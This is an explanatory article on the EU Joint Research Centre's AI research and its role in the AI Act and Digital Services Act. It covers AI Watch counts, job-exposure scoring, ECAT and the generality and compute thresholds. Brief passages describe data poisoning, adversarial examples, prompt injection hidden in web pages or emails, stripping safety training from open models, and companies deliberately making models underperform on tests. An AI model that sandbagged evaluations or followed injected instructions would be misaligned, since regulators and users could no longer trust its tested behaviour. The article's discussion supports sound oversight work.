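These figures show how many organisations mention AI, which is a poor measure of strength. A start-up with five employees and Google each count as one player. A company can add "machine learning" to its description without doing any, while a manufacturer that uses AI in its factories may never mention it. Some keywords also overlap, so the same player could appear under several technologies. Craglia and colleagues noted that they had searched only English-language research, which probably undercounted China. This makes China's lead in research players more convincing, since it appeared despite the missing Chinese papers, but the near tie in the total much less so.

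The tie had ended by the next full count, for 2009–2020, in which the Joint Research Centre (2021) found that the leader had 13,762 players, second place had 11,381 and third place had only 5,932. The United Kingdom, which had a quarter of the EU's players in the 2018 report, had since left the Union.

The JRC also counted university courses by searching programme descriptions for AI keywords. It searched mainly courses taught in English, which again favours some countries over others. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), an annual survey of AI for which three JRC researchers supplied data, found that most specialised AI programmes in the EU were master's degrees. Robotics and automation was the most common subject in specialised bachelor's and master's programmes, and machine learning was the most common in short courses. Course descriptions give little information about how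 much AI students learn or how many enrol.

AI Watch revised its definition of AI after the Commission proposed the AI Act, which contained its own legal definition. The Joint Research Centre added the legal definition but kept the keywords, because a legal text can't be used as a database query. The 2020 categories have also become dated, because they separate language, vision and planning, while a single large model can now do all three.

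### HUMAINT and the effects of AI on people

AI Watch mostly studied organisations. A related project in Seville, HUMAINT, studied how AI affects human behaviour and decisions. Its four subjects were algorithms in criminal justice, jobs, robots that interact with children, and music and culture.

In 2019 Songül Tolan, Marius Miron, Emilia Gómez and Carlos Castillo studied the fairness of machine-learning models that predict which young offenders will reoffend. They used records from the juvenile justice system in Catalonia and compared the models with SAVRY, a structured questionnaire that professionals fill in. The models were slightly more accurate, but they were more likely to wrongly predict that men and foreigners would reoffend, because they had learned from data in which reoffending rates differed by sex and nationality.

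Researchers measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard tests such as recognising objects in photographs or playing Go. These tests do not correspond directly to jobs, so it is hard to say which workers a better score will affect. Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job*, proposed linking benchmarks to jobs through the mental abilities that both require. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, refined the method and applied it to 119 occupations, using 59 work tasks, 14 cognitive abilities and 328 benchmarks.

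For a general office clerk, for example, surveys of workers and an American occupational database show how much each task matters in the job, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six researchers from different disciplines then judged which abilities each task absolutely requires, and an ability counted if at least two of them chose it. All six chose comprehension and communication for writing letters and emails, and quantitative reasoning for calculating prices. Only one chose memory for calculating prices, so it did not count.

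Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clerk's job consists only of writing emails, at an intensity of 0.9, and calculating prices, at 0.5. Comprehension and communication each score 0.9 and quantitative reasoning scores 0.5, a total of 2.3. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. (With the full list, the researchers first average similar tasks, so that a task does not count double because two surveys asked about it.)

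The other half of the calculation is how much attention AI researchers give to each ability. Tolan and colleagues worked this out from the number of documents in an online AI archive that mentioned each benchmark, and from the abilities that each benchmark requires. A job's exposure is then:

exposure = sum over all abilities of (ability's share of the job × ability's share of AI research)

If 12% of AI research concerned comprehension, 6% communication and 10% quantitative reasoning, the imaginary clerk would score about 0.09. This score is useful only for ranking occupations. With the real data, general office clerks scored 0.798, meaning they were more exposed than roughly 80% of the occupations.

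Doctors scored 0.714 for exposure to AI and heavy truck and bus drivers 0.227, while electrotechnology engineers had the highest score. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, whereas earlier waves of automation had mainly affected jobs with mid-level pay. Most of the exposure came from abilities that deal with ideas, such as comprehension and searching for information. Dividing by the total lowers the scores of jobs that need many abilities. A surgeon, for example, needs both good vision and skilled hands, so progress in computer vision alone affects surgery less than it affects sorting offensive images.

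Tolan and colleagues thought AI would more often help workers than replace them, at least in the short and medium term, but their method measures exposure to AI, which could mean either. The method also leaves out costs, regulation and the reorganisation that companies need before they can use AI.

The ranking is sensitive to which abilities are assigned to each task. When the researchers varied these assignments, the score for office clerks ranged only from 0.664 to 0.857, but the score for train drivers ranged from 0.252 to 0.966. The measure of research attention also looks noisy. DRIVE, a collection of retinal images, scored more than 60 times as high as SQuAD, a leading reading comprehension test, most likely because "drive" is an ordinary English word. The exposure scores correlated only weakly with three other published measures, at below 0.5 in each case.

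The study's biggest limitation is that its benchmark data end in 2018. At that time, Tolan and colleagues found almost no research on social interaction or on judging one's own abilities, and they did not expect AI to affect work with people in the near future. Chatbots based on large language models have since entered customer service, teaching and counselling. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* still links benchmarks to jobs through abilities, but it uses 52 abilities. It also measures how fast AI's scores improve instead of how much researchers write about each test, since a problem can be widely studied without being solved.

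### Robustness and explainability

Ispra's cybersecurity researchers studied how to tell whether an AI system is safe enough to use. Ronan Hamon, Henrik Junklewitz and Ignacio Sanchez published *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, the year the Commission set out its plans for AI regulation in a white paper. Junklewitz and Sanchez had also contributed to the 2018 report.

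A robust system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when somebody attacks it. The report describes two main kinds of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a trained system to make a mistake. A few stickers on a road sign can make a car's camera misread it, even though a human driver would hardly notice them. Developers can clean the training data, train the system on adversarial examples, test it more widely or try to prove mathematically that small changes to the input will not alter the output. None of these was a complete solution, and proofs were practical only for small systems.

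Explainability concerns whether people can understand why a system produced a particular output. Developers can choose a model simple enough to follow, such as a short list of rules, or use a separate method to estimate which inputs most affected a complex model's output. The second approach is more flexible, but its explanations are approximate and may be wrong.

Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez recommended that regulators develop standard tests of robustness suited to each use, along with a list of known weaknesses. They also suggested assessing an AI system's effects on society before it is used, modelled on the assessments that EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The Commission had these practical recommendations before it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The technical part of the report has needed more revision because it dealt mainly with systems trained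 for one task, whereas an attacker can now mislead a language model by hiding ordinary written instructions in a web page or email that it reads.

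## Research for EU AI rules, 2021–2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, on 21 April 2021. Until then the JRC had mostly described AI, for example by counting the organisations that work on it or estimating which jobs it might affect. But officials who apply a law have to decide whether a given product meets its requirements, so the JRC also began to work on standards, tests and thresholds. The JRC had supported the drafting of the Act since 2020, according to the editors' note in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

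The JRC supplies evidence and methods but doesn't apply the rules. The Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT, prepared the AI Act. The department's AI Office, set up in 2024, applies the part of the Act on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Only the Commission can enforce this part, and it has had the power to fine companies since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office is free to ignore the JRC's evidence and methods.

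The JRC also continued its descriptive work, publishing an outlook report on generative AI in June 2025. IDPC's *The European Commission publishes the Generative AI Outlook Report 2025* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, summarises the report. The JRC expected large productivity gains in sectors such as healthcare and education, along with risks that affect many policy areas at once.

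### Comparing standards with the AI Act

The 2021 proposal set requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that sort job applications. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but only in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the law gives no figure. Technical standards are supposed to provide the details. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has officially recognised, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers.

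In 2021 Stefano Nativi and Sarah De Nigris of the JRC compared existing and planned standards from international and European bodies with the requirements of the proposed AI Act, to see what Europe could reuse. Later JRC analyses, led by Josep Soler Garrido, showed that a standard could cover the right subject but have a different purpose from the Act's. The international standard for risk management, for instance, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually those of the company using the standard. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment program that rejects qualified women may pose little risk to the company that sells it, so the company could follow the standard and still break the law.

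In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fit the Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The JRC had started pointing out gaps four years earlier, but it could only advise the committees of outside experts who write the standards.

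### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The JRC is closer to enforcement under another law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks from the algorithms that recommend content. Checking whether a company's assessment is correct is difficult without engineers who understand such algorithms.

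The JRC opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville on 18 April 2023 for this purpose. ECAT contributes scientific and technical expertise, but the Commission alone supervises and enforces these obligations, as Ballario and colleagues explain. BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a notice from a Bavarian research organisation, overstates the centre's role by giving its primary task as enforcing the law. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to develop expertise and lets it demand that a platform explain how its algorithms are designed and tested, but it doesn't set up the centre.

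The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the JRC, headed by Alberto Pena Fernández, that works closely with DG CONNECT. Its staff combine technical knowledge with knowledge of law, economics and ethics. According to its *About ECAT* (2026), the centre inspects algorithms, runs technical tests and advises on giving regulators and researchers access to platforms' data. It also does its own research on the long-term effects of recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees.

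Testers often use artificial accounts to study a recommender system from outside. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a video app pushes teenagers towards extreme dieting. Testers could create two groups of accounts with the same stated age, have one group watch dieting videos to the end and the other skip them, and record the next few hundred recommendations for each account. If dieting videos soon fill the first group's feed, the system reacts strongly to a brief interest. But artificial accounts behave more simply than real teenagers, and the test can't show why the system reacts this way or whether the company knew. Investigators need internal documents, data and explanations from the company's engineers to find that out, and the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to demand them.

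In August 2024 the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2024) reported that it had contributed to case investigations and to delegated acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. So DG CONNECT uses its work. Its influence is harder to judge from outside, because the Commission presents its findings against a platform as its own and seldom says who produced which technical evidence.

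### Measuring whether a model is general-purpose

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, which didn't suit large language models, since one model can both write poems and screen job applicants. The Parliament and the Council therefore added rules for general-purpose AI models, and reached agreement in December 2023. Developers of all such models must document them and respect copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents.

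The final text defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't define "competently" or "wide". The JRC first studied the problem internally, with two outside experts, and concluded that more research was needed. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six of their studies on 14 October 2025. Emilia Gómez, who had worked on the HUMAINT project, edited the collection with David Fernández Llorca. The studies give the experts' opinions, not the position of the JRC or the Commission.

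Burden and colleagues wrote the study on generality. They started from the 14 cognitive abilities that the HUMAINT researchers had used to estimate the effect of AI on jobs, and chose four that they considered essential:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They rejected the usual practice of averaging a model's scores on several benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Going from 90% to 100% on one test may be much harder than going from 30% to 40% on another. They instead recommended ADeLe, a method that rates the difficulty of each question separately. A language model uses detailed written criteria to rate how much each of more than 16,000 questions demands of each ability. A long but simple text, for example, might need a lot of attention and very little reasoning.

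The model being tested then answers the questions. To measure its reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluators take the questions that need level 3 reasoning, leave out any that need more than level 3 in another ability, and calculate the share of correct answers. The model's score for reasoning is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

In an invented example, a model answers 80% of the reasoning questions correctly at level 2, 65% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, which gives it a reasoning score of 4. It also scores 4 for attention, 4.5 for comprehension and 3 for abstraction, so its average is 3.875. The model narrowly fails if its average must be at least 4, but passes if it must reach 4 in at least three of the four abilities.

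Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 real models. The type of average made little difference, but the threshold made a lot.

| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
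| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They left the threshold to the authorities but wrote favourably of 4.0, which they thought would capture the models people intuitively consider general-purpose. They gave GPT-4o as an example, but its score of 3.90 is just too low. Llama 3.1 405B would also fall below 4.0. Meta trained that model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, enough for the AI Act to presume that it poses a systemic risk. A model powerful enough for the strictest rules should also be general enough for the basic ones, so 4.0 is probably too high. Even a threshold of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT.

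The scale also needs more work. Burden and colleagues wanted each level to correspond to a share of the human population, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. Confirming level 5 directly would take around 100,000 participants, so they suggested estimating the upper levels from results at the lower ones. Pacchiardi and Martínez-Plumed also had a mild and open conflict of interest, because they had helped to develop ADeLe.

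### What the Commission adopted

The Commission chose a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), published in final form on 18 July 2025. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. When the Commission opened a public consultation on the guidelines in April, it stated that the JRC was providing scientific evidence for them (European Commission, 2025).

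Developers can estimate this number without testing the model at all. A common approximation, which Burden and colleagues also use, is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. By this formula, a model with one billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The draft had suggested a threshold of 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it because the smaller models in its list of examples came from universities and non-profit groups that had built them only for research.

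The Commission acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of generality but wanted a rule that small companies could check easily. It also considered it unfeasible to list every ability a general-purpose model must have. Abilities still matter in exceptional cases. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech meets the numerical criterion but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model can also fall short of the criterion and still count as general-purpose if it proves very versatile. The Commission may take benchmarks into account in future, so a test like ADeLe could become useful for disputed cases.

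Compute was a reasonable choice for a first version because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas the ability test had no settled threshold and no completed human scale. The experts' own results show the weakness of compute, since a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored higher than a Llama model with 405 billion. As small models improve, more of them will be versatile without reaching 10²³ operations, and the Commission will have to rely more on the exception.

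The JRC's influence on the result is hard to judge. The guidelines credit its expert pool, and one of the six studies dealt with compute thresholds, so the Commission may have rejected one group's proposal and followed another's advice. The public consultation closed on 22 May 2025, almost five months before the JRC published the studies, so the companies and campaigners who took part couldn't use the final studies to challenge the draft.

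### When a modified model counts as new

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. If the adapted model counts as a new model, the company takes on a developer's obligations. Another study in the collection proposed deciding whether a model is new by how much its behaviour has changed.

One method compares the four ability scores before and after the modification and adds up the differences. If a model's scores go from 4, 4, 4 and 3 to 4, 4, 3 and 3.5, the total change is 1.5. A second method compares the two versions' answers question by question. It can detect changes even when the model gets just as many answers right, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. The experts preferred the first method because the law is about broad abilities. They left the size of the permitted change to policymakers.

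Since testing every modified model would be expensive, they also considered indirect measures, such as the amount of compute or data used for the modification. But the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on the training method, and removing a skill from a model is easier than adding one. They recommended experiments on the most common kinds of modification before anyone relied on such a measure.

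The Commission also used compute to decide when a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies making small changes should not bear all the obligations. The rule achieves this, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Researchers have removed the safety training from openly available models with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's obligations.

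### Capabilities, safety tests and systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing such a risk, so it needs a way to identify them.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed combining several capability benchmarks into one score. Each benchmark's weight would be set by principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the pattern explaining most of the differences between models. The authorities would then choose a reference model and base the threshold on its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended updating the method every six months and taking measures against companies that deliberately make their models underperform.

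A high capability score doesn't necessarily mean high risk, though, and a weaker model might still help someone plan a cyberattack. A companion study therefore recommended adding safety benchmarks, which test directly whether a model gives harmful answers or behaves dangerously. To limit the cost, all models would first take relatively cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would then take detailed tests, for example on biological weapons.

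In mid-2025 the benchmarks for cyberattacks were fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. A fixed set of questions also can't cover every form of misuse, and a model may have seen the questions during training. If a model gives usable instructions for an attack, the regulator knows that it can do so, but a refusal doesn't prove the model is safe, because a more skilful user might still get the instructions. The study therefore called for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and for monitoring after release.

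JRC researchers had reached similar conclusions about benchmarks in general. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Maria Eriksson, Gómez, Fernández Llorca and others reviewed about 100 critical studies and warned that many benchmarks were unreliable, citing problems such as gaming and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. The JRC was also helping the AI Office find usable benchmarks.

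The companies that build the models also have much of the expertise needed to test them. The safety study discloses discussions with researchers at Google DeepMind, whose models such tests would assess, and with an expert from MLCommons, which publishes one of the benchmarks in the study. A regulator could hardly avoid such contacts altogether, but they are a reason for the AI Office to have tests checked by people with no stake in the results.

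### Using AI in the JRC's own research

The JRC also uses the technology it helps to regulate. Since 2023 its staff have had access to large language models through GPT@JRC, an internal platform designed to meet the Commission's security and data protection rules. The Commission introduced a similar tool, GPT@EC, for its wider staff in 2024.

In August 2026 the JRC published two studies of AI in the life sciences. One of them, *Biological AI models* (2026), covers the capabilities of 480 models, the computing infrastructure they need and how ready they are for practical use. Biological models learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences, much as language models learn from text. Scientists can use them to predict the structure of proteins or design new proteins.

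Under the Commission's guidelines, a biological model that generates only protein sequences would normally fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model, however much compute its developer used, because it can't write text or produce images. The guidelines exclude models of weather and physical systems for the same reason. Yet the code of practice for general-purpose models lists biological weapons among the systemic risks that developers must assess. A specialised biological model could be relevant to that risk without being subject to the code, so a survey of such models is useful to policymakers even though most of the models have nothing to do with weapons.

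The second study was about disease surveillance, an older subject at Ispra, where MedISys has searched the news for early signs of epidemics since the 2000s. Reports of an outbreak are often scattered across many sources, and someone has to combine them. According to the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), AI can help do this faster than manual review. The research was exploratory, and the JRC considers human oversight essential before health authorities use such tools in practice. A program that counts the same patients twice or confuses two outbreaks could cause a false alarm or a late response.

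In September 2026 the JRC launched a Security Research and Innovation Campus. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC launches Security Research and Innovation Campus* (2026) describes its purpose as bringing Europe's security community together to test technologies and put them into use quickly. This gives the JRC a role in spreading new technology as well as checking it. Testing can help deployment by finding faults before the police or border guards buy a system, but pressure to deploy quickly could leave less time for testing.
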